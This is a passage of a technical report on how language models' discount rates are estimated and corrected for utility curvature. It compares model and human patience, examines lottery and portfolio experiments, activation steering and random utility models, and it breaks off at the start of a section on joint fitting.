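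A sharp switch point does not prove that a model has an orderly preference. Answering as a heroin patient, Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later sum was $925. Its reasoning was nearly the same both times and favoured taking the $47. A researcher who recorded only the switch point would have computed k to three decimal places without seeing that the model's reasoning contradicted its choice to wait.

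### Comparisons with people

Goli and Singh conclude that GPT-4 is less patient than people, while Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that models discount several times less steeply than people do. Converting the published rates into a sum of money shows that the models' answers were much alike in the two studies, so the contrasting conclusions are not good evidence that models changed between them.

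| Chooser | Published rate | Sum in 100 days that equals $100 now |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, paid in dollars | 118.8% a year | $124 |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | k = 0.0025 a day | $125 |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude, questionnaire | k = 0.0016 a day | $116 |
| 16 models choosing for a user | 3.8 to 11.4% a year | $101 to $103 |
| Danish adults | 25.2% a year | $106 |
| Human controls, questionnaire | k = 0.013 a day | $230 |

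*Illustrative calculations under linear utility.*

GPT-4 and Qwen3-4B require almost the same compensation for waiting. The conclusions about their patience relative to people differ because the models were compared with different groups of people. The Danish study used much larger sums, offered no immediate payments and showed participants the interest rates, all of which can lower people's discount rates. The questionnaire offers immediate payments of a few tens of dollars. A claim that a model is more or less patient than people therefore means little without the amounts, the dates and the human study used for comparison.

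Even when a person and a model answer identical questions, linear utility can distort the comparison. With power utility and no background consumption, the conversion formula gives:

ln(1 + m_model)/ln(1 + m_people) = [(1 − r_people)/(1 − r_model)] × [ln(1 + δ_model)/ln(1 + δ_people)]

Researchers observe the ratio on the left, expressed in continuously compounded rates. It equals the ratio of the utility discount rates only if people and the model have the same utility curvature. If people's utility is more concave than the model's, the model looks more patient relative to people than it is.

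The questionnaire results show how large the effect could be. At a delay of 100 days, the later sum must be 2.3 times the immediate one for the person to wait, and 1.16 times for the model, using the lowest model figure of k = 0.0016. If r is 0.5 for the person, the larger sum has √2.3, or 1.517, times the utility of the smaller one, so the person's k for utility is 0.517/100, or about 0.0052. If the model has linear utility, its k is still 0.0016. The gap in k is therefore eightfold in money but only about threefold in utility.

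| Assumed curvature | People's k | Model's k | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both linear | 0.0130 | 0.0016 | 8.1 |
| People r = 0.018, model linear | 0.0127 | 0.0016 | 7.9 |
| People r = 0.5, model linear | 0.0052 | 0.0016 | 3.2 |
| Both r = 0.5 | 0.0052 | 0.0008 | 6.7 |
| People linear, model r = 0.5 | 0.0130 | 0.0008 | 16.9 |

*Illustrative calculations for a 100-day delay with no background consumption.*

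The second row uses the curvature that Cheung measured from students' choices over time, and the third uses a value close to what lottery choices in several human studies imply. The dispute over how to measure people's curvature therefore also affects comparisons with models. If the estimates from choices over time are right, accounting for people's curvature barely changes the gap. The gap would close completely only if people's r were about 0.82, which is higher than the average in the Danish lottery experiment.

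Background consumption would shrink the correction here too. If the person in the third row chooses between $100 and $230 and has another $100 to spend at each date, the gap is about sixfold instead of threefold. The correction also depends on the delay. A power of a hyperbolic function is not itself hyperbolic, so no single corrected k fits every delay. With no background consumption, the same assumptions give a fourfold gap at one week and a 2.4-fold gap at one year.

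Correcting only one of two discount rates for utility curvature can also distort the comparison. Goli and Singh compare GPT-4's rate of 128.7 percent for kroner with the Danish rate of 25.2 percent. Both figures assume linear utility, and GPT-4's is about five times as high. Compared with the corrected Danish rate of 10.1 percent, GPT-4's uncorrected rate would be almost 13 times as high, even though the answers from GPT-4 and the Danes would be the same. A fair comparison of utility discount rates also needs a value of r for GPT-4, which cannot be estimated from dated choices alone.

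## Experiments on the risk attitudes of language models and the correction they imply

Converting a language model's money discount rate into a utility discount rate requires knowing the model's own utility curvature. Several teams have estimated this curvature from models' choices between risky options. Their estimates range from clear risk aversion to none, sometimes for the same model, and most are not in the form the conversion formula requires.

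### Portfolio choices

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, given each one's expected return and standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies around its average. One option might return 5 percent a year with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and the other 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. Buchanan and Foster showed every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first option. They then estimated risk aversion from the scores the models gave to each letter or, where companies don't reveal these scores, from repeated answers.

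They assumed that a model values a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ at:

V = μ − b(σ² + μ²)

This is the expected value of a quadratic utility function, x − bx², where x is the return in percent. Utility is linear when b is zero and concave when b is positive.

All 12 models were risk averse. The estimates of b ran from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, a wide enough range to change some choices. For example, suppose one portfolio has an average return of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10, and another has an average return of 10 percent with a standard deviation of 30. A model should choose the riskier one if its b is below 0.0057. Eight of the models should do so, while Ministral, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and the smaller Llama model should not.

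The values of b are small only because the returns are in percentage points. If the researchers had written 5 percent as 0.05, the same choices would have given values of b 100 times as large, from 0.31 to 1.14. The parameter r has no units, so this choice does not affect it. Someone who mistook b for r would conclude that all these models have practically linear utility, since an r of 0.0114 lowers a money discount rate of 20 percent only to 19.8 percent.

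Relative risk aversion, −W × u″(W)/u′(W), where W is total wealth, doesn't depend on units. For power utility with no background consumption, it equals r. For the quadratic function above, it equals 200b at a return of zero, or about 0.6 to 2.3 for these models.

Even these figures can't be used as r for a choice between $100 and $120, because they describe gains and losses on a whole portfolio. The portfolio's value stands in for background consumption, ω, and the prompt doesn't state it. For a chooser with Ministral's relative risk aversion of 2.27 and a money discount rate of 20 percent, the utility discount rate is 17.6 percent if the portfolio is worth $1,000, 19.7 percent if it is worth $10,000 and almost exactly 20 percent if it is worth $100,000. With ω = 0, the conversion formula does not work, because 2.27 is above 1.

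The quadratic form also describes large gains poorly. Utility peaks at a return of 1/(2b), which is 44 percent for Ministral, and falls above that. This may be an acceptable approximation for ordinary returns, but GPT-4 chose to wait a year only for more than twice the money, and a curve that turns down at 44 percent can't describe that choice.

The estimates also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same portfolios in a more compact format, Ministral's b fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which lowers its relative risk aversion from 1.8 to 0.03. Letting models reason first lowered b for two of the four models tested and raised it for the other two.

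This instability probably comes from the models and not from the estimation method, because the method can find a stable risk attitude when a model has one. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if b were 0.0001 or 0.0045, then estimated b from portfolio pairs that were not in the training data. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456.

### Rival utility functions

Before using a model's curvature to correct its discount rate, a researcher should check that the fitted utility function predicts the model's choices. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, did this for six small open models. They generated pairs of lotteries with average payouts between $100 and $1,000, recorded which lottery each model chose, fitted ten types of utility function to the answers, and tested the functions on held-out choices.

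| Model | Best-fitting function | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Epstein-Zin | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Power | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Power | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | Epstein-Zin | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Epstein-Zin | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Expo-power | 60.1% |

*Results from Wang and colleagues. The power function is in its constant relative risk aversion form.*

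The two Instruct models, trained to follow instructions, were the most predictable, and the distilled DeepSeek model, trained to reason, was the least. Random guessing between two lotteries would be right half the time, so a function that predicts 60 percent of choices gives little reason to believe that the model has a utility curve. A researcher could still estimate r from that function, but the estimate would not be useful.

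Wang and colleagues also report that the best-fitting functions were often not concave. For a model with convex utility, the correction would raise the discount rate instead of lowering it.

Even the best fit in the table doesn't give a usable r. Epstein-Zin utility has one parameter for risk aversion and another for willingness to move consumption between dates. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, risk aversion was 3.5, which makes a coin toss between $100 and $200 worth about $123, compared with its average of $150. But correcting the discount rate requires the other parameter, which can't be estimated from lotteries without dates.

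The estimates for the base version of the same Llama model barely differ from the researchers' starting assumptions. They used a Bayesian method, which starts from an assumed distribution for each parameter and updates it with the data. For the willingness to move consumption, they assumed a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the updated values were 1.06 and 0.51. For the yearly discount factor, they assumed a mean of 0.5 and obtained 0.48. This discount factor is little more than the starting assumption, even though it looks like extreme impatience.

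A standard questionnaire can't replace a measurement of curvature. On a 13-item test of financial risk tolerance, all six models scored in the average range under a neutral prompt, even though their lottery choices fitted different kinds of curve. Every model's score fell when the prompt asked it to play a cautious investor and rose when the prompt asked it to play an aggressive one. Measured curvature therefore applies to a model in a particular role, and researchers should use it to correct only discount rates measured in that role.

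### Lottery answers at expected value

In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Ashok (2025) asked the same models about both lotteries and delayed payments. They took 14 questions from a survey conducted in 53 countries and asked them in 100 separate sessions with each of seven models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1. They asked for the most the model would pay to play each lottery, and for the later sum that would be as good as $100 now.

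| Question | Median of the seven models | Median of all countries and models |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a 60% chance of $100 | $60 | $13.70 |
| Pay for a 60% chance of $400 | $240 | $25 |
| Pay for a 60% chance of $10,000 | $6,000 | $100 |
| As good in one year as $100 now | $105 | $200 |
| As good in ten years as $100 now | $259 | $1,000 |

*Results from Erdem and Ashok. The last column is mostly human, since it covers 53 countries and seven models.*

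Most of the models' lottery answers equal the average payouts exactly, which implies an r of 0. Their lowest answer to the first question was $59, which implies an r of about 0.03. At that r, a money discount rate of 5 percent becomes 4.8 percent and a rate of 10 percent becomes 9.7 percent, so the correction is negligible. One model, however, would pay only $160 for the 60 percent chance of $400, which implies an r of 0.44.

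The answers about delay also look like calculations, although the prompt asked for the model's own preference and said that no calculation was needed. At 10 percent compound interest, $100 grows to $259.37 in ten years. The highest answer among the models, $310, matches growth at 12 percent. If the models calculated average payouts for the lotteries and compound interest for the delays, linear utility describes both calculations.

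However, they used different interest rates for the two delays. The median answers imply 5 percent a year over one year and 10 percent a year over ten. Concave utility with background consumption can make the rate rise with the delay when the sooner sum is fixed, but the lottery answers imply utility too close to linear to explain a rise this large.

Erdem and Ashok, by contrast, fit a quasi-hyperbolic function and report that several models have a yearly discount factor above 1, meaning that they value later utility more than earlier utility. They take this as a sign of incoherent reasoning, but their summary figures contradict the finding. In their formula, a model with a factor above 1 would accept less money after ten years than after one. No model's median answer was above $110 for a one-year delay or below $150 for a ten-year delay. The overall medians of $105 and $259 give a yearly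 factor of about 0.90.

The models' answers to a question that offered $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month are a better sign of inconsistency. The seven models split five to two, so at least two took the $3,400. Giving up $400 to avoid a month's wait implies a money discount rate of at least 280 percent a year, yet no model gave an indifference point above $110 for a year's wait. Calculating an indifference point and choosing between two offers may be different tasks for a model, in which case a curvature correction estimated from one would not apply to the other.

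The survey also shows how much curvature could affect comparisons with people. With no background consumption, paying at most $13.70 for a 60 percent chance of $100 implies an r of 0.74. The table below uses this value to convert the human answers, but leaves the models' answers unconverted because their r is close to zero.

| Delay | Mostly human m | Corrected with r = 0.74 | Models' m |
|---|---|---|---|
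| 1 year | 100% | 19.5% | 5% |
| 10 years | 25.9% | 6.1% | 10% |

*Illustrative calculations from the medians above, with ω = 0.*

Over ten years, the models look much more patient than people before the correction and less patient after it. This reversal depends on taking the human lottery answers at face value, which is hard to do because many people don't have $6,000 to spend on a ticket, even if they would like to play, while a model has no budget to limit its answer. If Cheung's estimate of curvature from choices over time is more accurate, the human rates barely change and the models remain more patient at both delays.

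### Why the same model can look risk averse and risk neutral

Both experiments tested GPT-4o. Its choices between portfolios imply a relative risk aversion of about 1.4, but its median answers to the lottery questions were at or near the average payout. The two results could be consistent if the imagined portfolio is large. A chooser with $100,000 and a relative risk aversion of 1.4 would value a 60 percent chance of $10,000 at about $5,840. Six of the seven models answered that question with exactly $6,000 and the other answered $5,750, which suggests that most of the models calculated the average.

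The difference may also come from the kind of text each prompt resembles. A question about expected returns and standard deviations reads like a finance textbook, where investors demand higher returns for taking risk, while a question about a 60 percent chance of $100 reads like a probability exercise.

Models copy attitudes to risk from text in the prompt. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and a Qwen model abstracts of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. One abstract reported that people weigh losses almost twice as heavily as gains, another 1.31 times as heavily and a third 1.07 times. The models showed more loss aversion in their own choices between gambles when the abstract reported more of it. However, the prompt told them to answer using only the information provided, which weakens this evidence.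 In another experiment, whose description mentions no such instruction, the models read that people preferred one of two equally valuable imaginary currencies and then preferred it themselves. The effect shrank as following the human preference became more costly.

The results suggest that a model's lottery answers may partly reproduce what the prompt or the training data contains about people's attitudes to risk, although loss aversion is not utility curvature and neither experiment involved delays. The model's answers about delay may reproduce what other texts contain about patience. If so, there is no particular reason for the two sets of answers to share a utility curve, yet any correction based on lotteries depends on that assumption.

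### Correcting GPT-4's discount rate

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, measured GPT-4's utility curvature and discounting, but didn't use the curvature to correct the discount rates. For gambles, they asked for the model's certainty equivalents and fitted a power function, x^α, where α = 1 − r. They also allowed for uneven weighting of probabilities. For delays, they offered a choice between up to $1,000 now and $1,000 later, with delays from one month to 50 years. They found the immediate sum at which half of the answers favoured waiting and fitted x/(1 + kd), where d is the delay. This formula is linear in x, so any curvature in the model's utility biases the estimate of k.

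Nine models took a preliminary test of whether they could follow the rules and answer consistently. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed for gambles. Three models passed for delays, and all three discounted more steeply than people do.

Both GPT-4 models gave probabilities of gains almost exactly their stated weight. Ross and colleagues describe the models' risk aversion as similar to people's in one passage and as lower than people's for gains in another. In a well-known human study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, α was 0.88, which corresponds to an r of 0.12, so GPT-4's r for gains should be no more than about 0.12.

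Correcting for this would change k only modestly. If a model is indifferent between $500 now and $1,000 in a year, k is 1 per year under linear utility and 0.84 with r = 0.12. The human discount rates in the comparison are also based on linear utility. If GPT-4's utility is closer to linear than people's, correcting both would lower the human rates by more and make GPT-4 look even less patient.

We can apply the same values to the 118.8 percent discount rate that Goli and Singh estimated for GPT-4 from its choices between dated dollar payments. At that rate, 1,000 units now are as good as 2,188 in a year.

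| Source of curvature | r | Background consumption ω | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish lottery choices | 0.741 | 0 | 22% |
| Danish lottery choices | 0.741 | 118 | 47% |
| Danish lottery choices | 0.741 | 1,000 | 78% |
| Danish lottery choices | 0.741 | Without limit | 119% |
| Tversky and Kahneman | 0.12 | 0 | 99% |

*Illustrative calculations for 1,000 units now against 2,188 in a year. ω is in the same units as the payments.*

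The Danish value of r was estimated with an ω of 118 kroner, so the Danish rows with other values of ω only show how sensitive the result is. Refitting r to the same lottery switch point for each ω, as in the Danish calculation, is a fairer test. It gives a δ of 32 percent with no background consumption and 67 percent with 11,800 units. For the Danes' own choices, refitting kept δ between 8 and 10 percent. Refitting stabilizes δ less here because GPT-4's choice extends down to 1,000 units, while most of the prizes in that lottery list were between 1,600 and 3,850, and curves that agree over the range of the prizes can differ below it.

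The last row is the most relevant to GPT-4, because its own answers to gambles suggest an r of 0.12 or less. Its utility discount rate would then be between 99 and 119 percent, and curvature would explain very little of its apparent impatience. This estimate combines two experiments that gave GPT-4 different instructions and may have used different versions of it. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4's attitude to losses depended on whether it played a person of a given age or advised one, which is a reason to be cautious about combining results across roles.

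The Danish rows would be relevant if GPT-4 was imitating a typical human participant, and Goli and Singh told it in their prompt to assume it was one. The relevant r would then be the curvature that GPT-4 attributes to people, which nobody has measured in that setting. Even then, correcting both discount rates with r = 0.741 and ω = 118 leaves GPT-4 far less patient than the Danish participants, at 47 percent compared with 10.1 percent.

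### What background consumption could mean for a model

The size of the correction in the table depends heavily on ω, and because a language model has no spending to look up, it isn't obvious what ω refers to.

Setting ω to zero, on the grounds that a model consumes nothing, gives the largest correction for any r between 0 and 1. But it also assumes that the model evaluates each reward as if there were no other money, which doesn't follow from the model having none of its own. A model trained on text written by people with incomes may answer as if it had some background income.

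When a model chooses on behalf of a user, ω could be the user's finances, which a prompt can state. The theory predicts that the model should require a smaller later payment when the user has more money. Suppose a model has r = 0.5 and a utility discount rate of 10 percent, and the sooner payment is $1,000. If the user has $100 to spend at each date, the model should require $1,159 after a year. If she has $10,000, it should require only $1,103. A model whose answers don't change in this direction is either not using the information or not applying concave utility to it.

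The test is harder to interpret than the calculation suggests. A model may recommend the immediate payment to a user with $100 because it assumes she has urgent bills. Such bills are a reason to expect her money to be worth more now than next year, so the assumption raises the money discount rate even if the model does not account for curvature in the size of the reward. The prompt would need to make clear that her finances will be the same at both dates.

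If the model is imitating a survey participant, ω is the spending money of an imaginary person. Its value might differ between prompts in English and Danish, or between a student and a retired person, even if the amounts offered are the same. Researchers also can't say whether 118 of Goli and Singh's tokens is a day's spending or a year's, because nobody knows what one token buys.

For most purposes, it is safer to treat ω as a parameter of the curve than as money the model has. A researcher can estimate both r and ω from answers to lottery questions that cover a wide range of prizes, but the estimates apply only within that range.

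### Steering a model towards risk aversion

If curvature inflates money discount rates, making a model more risk averse should make it appear less patient. Leng and Nguyen report this effect in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025). They gave several models contrasting prompts that drew out risk-averse or risk-seeking answers, and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. From these, they identified a single direction that ordered the models' lottery choices from risk averse to risk seeking.

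They then shifted the activations slightly along that direction while the models answered other questions. A shift towards risk aversion raised the implied discount rate, and a shift towards risk seeking lowered it. The same shifts had only a weak effect on how models divided money between themselves and others, so the intervention did not simply disrupt all economic choices.

Leng and Nguyen conclude that one internal dimension governs both risk and time preferences, and that the models have learned a relationship between the two. For example, that dimension might represent a general preference for the safe option, and the models might treat money now as safer than money later. In that case, the steering did change how the models treated delay.

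But the steering could also produce this result by changing only the curvature of utility, not the treatment of delay. An implied rate calculated from dollar amounts, as is usual in this literature, has to rise when utility becomes more concave. The middle column of the table shows this effect for a model with a constant utility discount rate of 10 percent.

| Curvature r | m if δ = 10% and payment is certain | m if δ = 0 and payment is 90% likely |
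|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (risk seeking) | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 (risk averse) | 21.0% | 23.5% |

*Illustrative calculations for a one-year delay with ω = 0.*

The last column shows a third possibility, in which the model doesn't discount later utility at all but suspects that the later payment might not arrive. If q is the probability that it arrives, a model is indifferent when:

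x₁^(1−r) = q × x₂^(1−r)/(1 + δ)

so that, for a one-year delay:

1 + m = [(1 + δ)/q]^(1/(1−r))

Doubt about the later payment has the same effect as discounting, and curvature magnifies both. In the simple case, a perfectly patient chooser had a money discount rate of zero whatever her curvature. If she has any doubt about the later payment, her rate is positive and rises as she becomes more risk averse. Steering might also affect q directly, by making a model treat promised payments as less likely to arrive.

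Correcting for curvature does not remove the effect of doubt about payment. In the last row of the table, the correction reduces the estimated rate from 23.5 percent to 11.1 percent, and the remainder is due entirely to doubt. Reporting that remainder as a utility discount rate would make a patient model that doubts it will be paid look impatient. GPT-4's explanations in Goli and Singh's experiment often mentioned risk and uncertainty, which suggests that this could be a problem in practice.

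Comparing models with people doesn't settle which explanation is right. Leng and Nguyen describe their result as the reverse of the human pattern, in which more risk-averse people tend to be more patient. But correcting human discount rates with lottery-based curvature can produce that pattern by itself, as it would have among the French students. The 2008 Danish study also found the opposite pattern. A money discount rate for models and a corrected rate for people could therefore move in opposite directions as risk aversion rises, even if models and people treat risk and time the same way.

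The size of the effect would be more informative than its direction. If steering raises the r implied by a model's lottery choices from 0 to 0.5, curvature alone would raise a money discount rate of 10 percent to 21 percent. Curvature would therefore be enough to explain a rise to 21 percent, although the match would not prove that it was the cause. If the rate rose to 40 percent, something else must have changed as well.

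A researcher can also vary only the chance of winning a fixed prize, as Laury and her co-authors did with people. A change in curvature then can't affect the estimated discount rate, as long as the model weights probabilities as stated. If steering still raises the rate, curvature is not the whole explanation, and the researcher has to determine whether the model doubts that the later reward will arrive or really treats delay differently.

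Comparing discount rates across delays can help separate doubt about whether later payments will arrive from discounting. If utility is linear and there is no other discounting, a fixed 10 percent chance that a later payment fails to arrive, regardless of the wait, implies a money discount rate of 254 percent a year at one month, 11.1 percent at one year and 2.1 percent at five years. The effect of this kind of doubt should also disappear when both payments are in the future and equally doubtful. Doubt that grows steadily with the wait is harder to detect, because a 10 percent chance of losing the payment in each year produces the same choices as a constant discount rate of 11.1 percent. Researchers can state in the prompt that both payments are guaranteed, but if a model's discount rate doesn't change, it may have had no doubts or may not have believed the guarantee.

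## How to elicit risk and time preferences jointly from a language model

Joint elicitation requires at least two answers from a language model, one about a lottery and one about a delay. For example, suppose a simulated chooser has r = 0.5, a utility discount rate of 10 percent and no background consumption.

This chooser values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $25. It is also indifferent between $100 now and $121 in a year, because $121 has a utility of 11, which a year's discounting reduces to 10, the utility of $100.

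The researcher sees only the $25 and the $121. With power utility and ω = 0, the certainty equivalent c of a chance p of winning h satisfies c^(1−r) = p × h^(1−r), so:

1 − r = ln p / ln(c/h) = ln 0.5 / ln 0.25 = 0.5

The conversion formula then gives δ = 1.21^0.5 − 1, or 10 percent. Under linear utility, the researcher would have reported 21 percent.

In practice, price lists give ranges rather than exact values. If the lottery list rises in steps of $10 and the dated list in steps of $5, the researcher learns only that the certainty equivalent is between $20 and $30 and the later sum is between $120 and $125. The utility discount rate could then be anywhere from 8.2 to 13.7 percent, even though the chooser made no mistakes.

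*Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) corrects stated time preferences for curvature using an Italian household survey that asked both a time question and a risk question. In four years, the survey asked people to imagine winning a sum equal to their household's yearly income, payable a year later. It asked the risk question, about a coin toss that would double or halve each euro invested, only in 2010. The correction for the other three years therefore relies on risk attitudes imputed from the 2010 answers.

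No published study appears to have used joint elicitation to correct a language model's discount rate. Ross and colleagues came close with GPT-4 but did not combine their two measurements.

### Uneven weighting of an even chance

The lottery answer is misleading if the chooser doesn't weight a probability of 0.5 as 0.5. Suppose the same simulated chooser weights it as 0.42. The lottery is now worth 4.2 units of utility instead of 5, so its certainty equivalent is $17.64. A researcher who assumes expected utility will compute 1 − r = ln 0.5/ln 0.1764, or 0.40, and report an r of 0.60. The $121 then implies a utility discount rate of 7.9 percent instead of 10 percent.

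In percentage terms, this error doesn't depend on the true curvature. If w is the weight the chooser gives to an even chance, the researcher's estimate of 1 − r is the true value times ln 0.5/ln w. With w = 0.42 this factor is 0.80, so the estimated continuously compounded utility discount rate is 20 percent too low.

A weight of 0.42 is plausible but on the low side for people. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of disappointment aversion, in which the chooser gives extra weight to the worse outcome. In a 50-50 lottery, the better prize gets a weight of 1/(2 + β), where β measures the aversion, so a weight of 0.42 requires a β of about 0.38. Kim and colleagues calculate a median β of 0.121 from an earlier human experiment, which implies a weight of 0.47 and an error of about 8 percent.

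A second lottery can expose the problem. For an even chance of $100 or $25, someone with an r of 0.60 and no weighting has a certainty equivalent of about $55, but the simulated chooser's is only about $50. A researcher who asked only about even chances of $100 or nothing would miss the difference. The lottery task therefore needs some lotteries with two positive prizes, and some with odds other than even if the researcher wants to estimate how the weighting varies.

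### Designing the questions

The lottery and time questions should use the same currency and range of amounts, and give the model the same role. If it chooses for a user in the time questions, it should choose for the same user in the lotteries. The time questions in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), for instance, fix the later payment at about $25, $55 or $85 and vary the immediate payment from $11 to $80, with delays of 7 to 180 days. Another set includes amounts as low as $6. The study reports only how often models chose the later payment. To estimate a utility discount rate from similar questions, a researcher would add lotteries with prizes from about $6 to $85.

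The prompt should give the user the same stated amount to spend on every date and guarantee every payment. The lottery should pay out on the same date as the sure alternative, so that any discounting affects both equally.

The experimenter should ask each question in a new session and offer only two options. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a third portfolio, worse than both of the others, changed the odds of a model choosing one of the original two over the other. On their scale, where 1 means no change, Gemma 4 scored 0.122, or roughly a 15-fold change in the odds. Putting an entire price list in one prompt, or adding a "no preference" option, could have a similar effect.

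The order of the options matters even more. When Buchanan and Foster offered the same portfolio as both A and B, GPT-4o gave one of the letters over 99 percent of the probability on average, whereas Llama 3.1 8B split it about 58 to 42. They consider this bias harmless because either letter leads to the same portfolio. On a price list, though, the options differ in amount and date even near the switch point, where the model is close to indifferent, so a bias towards one letter could determine the answer. The researcher should therefore ask every question in both orders, because shuffling at random balances the order only on average.

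Human lottery choices may exaggerate the curvature that matters for discounting, so it is worth including some choices between packages that pay on two dates, as in convex time budgets. If these choices imply a very different curvature r from the lotteries, the researcher should report the discount rate corrected with each value.

### Token scores as random utility

A model's probabilities for "A" and "B" come from a score, called a logit, that it computes for each token. When the model samples its answer, the odds depend on the gap between the scores:

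P(A)/P(B) = exp[(u_A − u_B)/T]

Here u_A and u_B are the scores and T is the sampling temperature, which the researcher can usually set. Buchanan and Foster show that this is equivalent to a random utility model, a standard economic model of noisy choice. In that model, each score is increased by T times a random shock from a particular bell-like distribution, and the option with the highest total is chosen. This produces the same probabilities, with the score as the utility and the temperature setting the amount of noise.

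If A's score is 1.5 higher than B's, the model picks A 82 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 95 percent at 0.5 and 68 percent at 2. Near zero, it always picks A. Any noise parameter estimated from sampled answers therefore partly reflects the temperature the researcher chose. Varying the temperature reveals nothing more about preferences, because it rescales every gap between scores by the same factor. Buchanan and Foster keep it at 1. They also turn off the common option of sampling only from the most likely tokens, because that option would distort the odds.

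An economist has to infer a person's utility index from choices, but if a model's weights are public, a researcher can read the gap between its scores for the two answer letters from a single pass. If she can't read the scores, she has to repeat the question and count how often the model chooses each option. With 100 samples, a share near one half has a standard error of five percentage points. She also has to repeat the question if the model reasons before answering, because the scores then depend on the reasoning it wrote that time.

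The equivalence is algebraic and holds for any scores, including those of a model that always prefers the letter A. To interpret a score gap as a utility gap, the researcher must assume that the score gap is the utility gap multiplied by a constant κ, which is the same for every question. Buchanan and Foster's estimates of κ ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4, so the same utility gap would produce a score gap almost 40 times as large in Gemma 4 as in Llama. In this form of the choice rule, the noise parameter μ is T/κ. Because κ may differ between lotteries and delays, each task needs its own noise parameter.

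Direct access to scores also helps correct for position bias, if the bias adds a constant to the score of one letter. Suppose A's score exceeds B's by 8.6 when the later payment is option A and by 6.6 when it is option B. Half the difference between these gaps is 1, so the model leans slightly towards the later payment once the bias is removed. Sampling would hardly reveal this preference, because the model would write "A" more than 99.8 percent of the time in both orders. For predicting which payment the model will actually choose, position is therefore the deciding factor.

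Finally, the probabilities of A and B may not sum to one. Llama 3.1 70B gave about a quarter of the probability to other tokens. The researcher can rescale the two to sum to one but should report how much was left over, because the choice is weaker evidence of a preference when the model was likely to refuse or write something else.

### Why a random utility model can fail to identify risk aversion

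A more risk-averse chooser should take the safe option more often. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, show that the usual random utility models can predict the reverse. They use the example of a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with 10 percent probability and $1 otherwise.

| Curvature r | Chance of taking the gamble |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
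| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 22% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 44% |

*Illustrative calculations for this gamble, with utility x^(1−r)/(1−r), noise of a fixed size and log utility at r = 1.*

Above an r of about 0.75, the predicted chance of gambling rises with risk aversion. For amounts above $1, the utility gap between the options shrinks towards zero as r grows, while the noise stays the same size, so the predicted chance approaches 50%. A model that takes the gamble a quarter of the time could therefore have an r of 0.5 or about 1.15. An r of 0.5 would halve a continuously compounded money discount rate when ω is zero, but the conversion formula doesn't work for an r of 1.15.

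The problem gets worse as payoffs grow, because the turning point falls towards the r at which the original two options are equally good, here 0.19. When Apesteguia and Ballester re-estimated risk aversion from the 2008 Danish data, the standard approach gave an average r of 0.66, and an alternative without this flaw gave 0.75. With no background consumption, the higher r alone would lower the continuous utility discount rate by about a quarter. Estimates of discounting can go wrong in the same way, but in practice only with very distant payments. For the Danish data, the two approaches gave money discount rates of 27 and 26 percent.

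Their alternative, the random parameter model, puts the noise in r itself, as if the chooser's attitude to risk varied slightly from one choice to the next. Apesteguia and Ballester (2024) later developed a version for risk and time preferences together. For a language model, this approach must also allow for outright mistakes. No value of r explains taking $90 over $100 on the same day, so the random parameter model gives that choice zero probability, but a language model sampled at a positive temperature will occasionally make it.

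Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, think the criticism of random utility went too far. An extremely risk-averse person considers almost only the worst outcome, so she may well be undecided between two gambles with the same worst outcome. They blame the choice of gambles, which reveal little about her risk aversion. Choices between a sure amount and a lottery avoid this problem if the researcher applies the noise to the difference between the sure amount and the lottery's certainty equivalent, because the certainty equivalent always falls as risk aversion (r) rises.

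Keffert and Schweizer also found that assuming the same noise level for everyone in the Danish data compressed individual estimates of r into a narrow range. Allowing each person a separate noise level gave results mostly in line with other methods. A shared noise level would be hard to justify for language models because their κ varies so much.

Sung and Wincelberg (2026) argue in *Risk Aversion Reversals* that separate noise levels don't fully solve the problem. In their example, Anne is more risk-averse (r = 0.8) than Bob (r = 0.3), whose choices are noisier. When the options are $10 for certain or an even chance of $4 or $16, Anne takes the certain amount 65 percent of the time and Bob 62 percent. When all the amounts triple, the fitted model predicts 69 percent for Anne and 74 percent for Bob, so Anne now appears less risk-averse than Bob. They prove that, with power utility, some pair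 of lotteries will produce such a reversal whatever the two people's noise levels.

Sung and Wincelberg recommend other families of utility function, one of which includes the power function with background consumption, as long as the choosers being compared have the same r and differ only in ω. That may suit comparisons between language models, for which ω is a parameter of the curve anyway. A simpler precaution is to keep the lottery prizes in the same range as the dated payments, so that the correction does not require extrapolating to other stakes.

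### Fitting the two tasks together

For a choice between a lottery and a sure amount s, and a choice between x₁ now and x₂ later, the researcher can write the odds as:

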